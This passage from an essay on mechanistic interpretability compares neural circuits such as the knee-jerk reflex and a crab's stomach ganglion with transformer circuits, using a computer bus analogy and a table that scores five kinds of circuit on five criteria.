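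Millière and Buckner offer a way to compare circuits in brains and transformers that doesn't require their connections to be similar. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour being explained. Citing the philosopher Carl Craver, they say neuroscientists look for such mechanisms at several levels, from molecules to memory. They see mechanistic interpretability as a similar project for neural networks, though they acknowledge major differences between evolved brains and engineered models.

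The knee jerk and the Mary-and-John circuit both suppress a competing response. In the knee jerk, inhibitory interneurons synapse onto motor neurons and keep the hamstrings from resisting the kick. The inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit keep the name movers from copying "John" by changing what they attend to. If "circuit" refers to the role, both cases qualify, even though they work by different mechanisms.

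This view explains why the two fields can use the same experimental logic. Neuroscientists silence cells or activate them with light, and transformer researchers remove or patch components. Both then check whether the behaviour changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Millière and Buckner note that activation patching is also called "interchange intervention", a name they credit to Geiger and colleagues.

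However, the definition of a mechanism is broad enough to include a clock, which is Millière and Buckner's own example of a simple mechanism, so two things can both be mechanisms without being circuits in any narrower sense. The comparison also depends on how finely researchers divide the system. Two mechanisms may match when the parts are whole heads but not when they are single neurons or features.

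Matching roles may not identify a unique mechanism either. Méloux and colleagues found that one small network responded to interventions exactly as two different algorithms predicted. A diagram that fits both a brain and a transformer would therefore not be enough to show that they implement the same mechanism. Even so, comparing roles seems the most useful way to keep a shared meaning of "circuit", because it doesn't treat virtual weights as artificial synapses.

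### A computer bus as a third case

The processor, memory and other devices in a computer can share a set of wires called a bus. To read a value from memory, the processor puts an address on the bus. All the devices receive the address, but only the one assigned to it responds.

When devices share a line, a wiring diagram shows that every device can reach every other but reveals little about which ones exchange data. An engineer can still look up the assigned addresses and rule out a response from any device that doesn't have the right one. A missing link can therefore be informative even on a shared line, if the rule for responding is exact. Peptides in the worm work somewhat like this, since only cells with a matching receptor respond.

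Millière and Buckner compare the residual stream to addressable memory, in which heads read and write in small subspaces that may not overlap. The comparison is helpful, but the size of the stream limits it. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can write to up to 64 of them. The 12 heads in one layer could in principle write to separate subspaces, but if each used all 64 dimensions, they would fill the stream, and heads in the other 11 layers would have to write to subspaces that overlap with theirs.

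Addressing in the stream is therefore approximate, as if each device on a bus responded strongly to its own address and slightly to almost every other one. A bus also usually keeps messages apart by carrying one at a time, whereas the stream holds all its messages at once, and they remain until another component cancels them. Query-key matching is the closest thing in a transformer to sending an address, but it selects a position in the text, while the weights determine the component.

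The bus analogy also shows how the meaning of "circuit" has shifted. An electrical engineer would call the wires and the devices on them a circuit, and an exchange between two devices a transfer. In transformers, a circuit is a selected pattern of exchanges over the residual stream, which every component shares.

### Five circuits compared

The table below compares two circuits from biology with three from transformer research, using five criteria:

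- Physical link: do the two parts have a connection of their own? In a transformer, this means a connection in the stored weights, since the same model can run on different chips.
- Informative absence: does a missing link rule out direct influence by that route?
- Fixed across tasks: do the same links apply when the task changes?
- Separable messages: can a receiver distinguish signals that arrive together?
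- Found by intervention: do researchers identify the links by changing one part and observing another?

The modulated ganglion is the group of neurons that controls the crab's stomach. The component circuit, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, is made of attention heads and MLPs.

| Circuit | Physical link | Informative absence | Fixed across tasks | Separable messages | Found by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
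| Reflex arc | Yes, a synapse | Yes, for synaptic influence | Mostly, though synapses can change strength | No, a motor neuron merges its inputs into one train of pulses | Partly, together with anatomy |
| Modulated ganglion | Yes for synapses, no for diffusing peptides | Only for synaptic influence | The wiring is, but its effects depend on the chemical state | Partly, through different receptors | Yes, together with anatomy |
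| Component circuit | No, only a shared stream | No, a missing arrow usually means a small effect | The weights are, but the selected edges are not | Partly, through overlapping directions | Yes, by patching |
| Attribution graph | Only in the replacement model | Weakly, and only for one prompt | No | Mostly, because each feature has its own edges | No, researchers calculate the edges and test some afterwards |
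| Sparse-weight circuit | Yes, non-zero weights to and from stream channels | Yes, apart from the effects of normalisation | The weights are, but the selected nodes are not | Mostly, because few components share a channel | Partly, by deleting nodes and reading the remaining weights |
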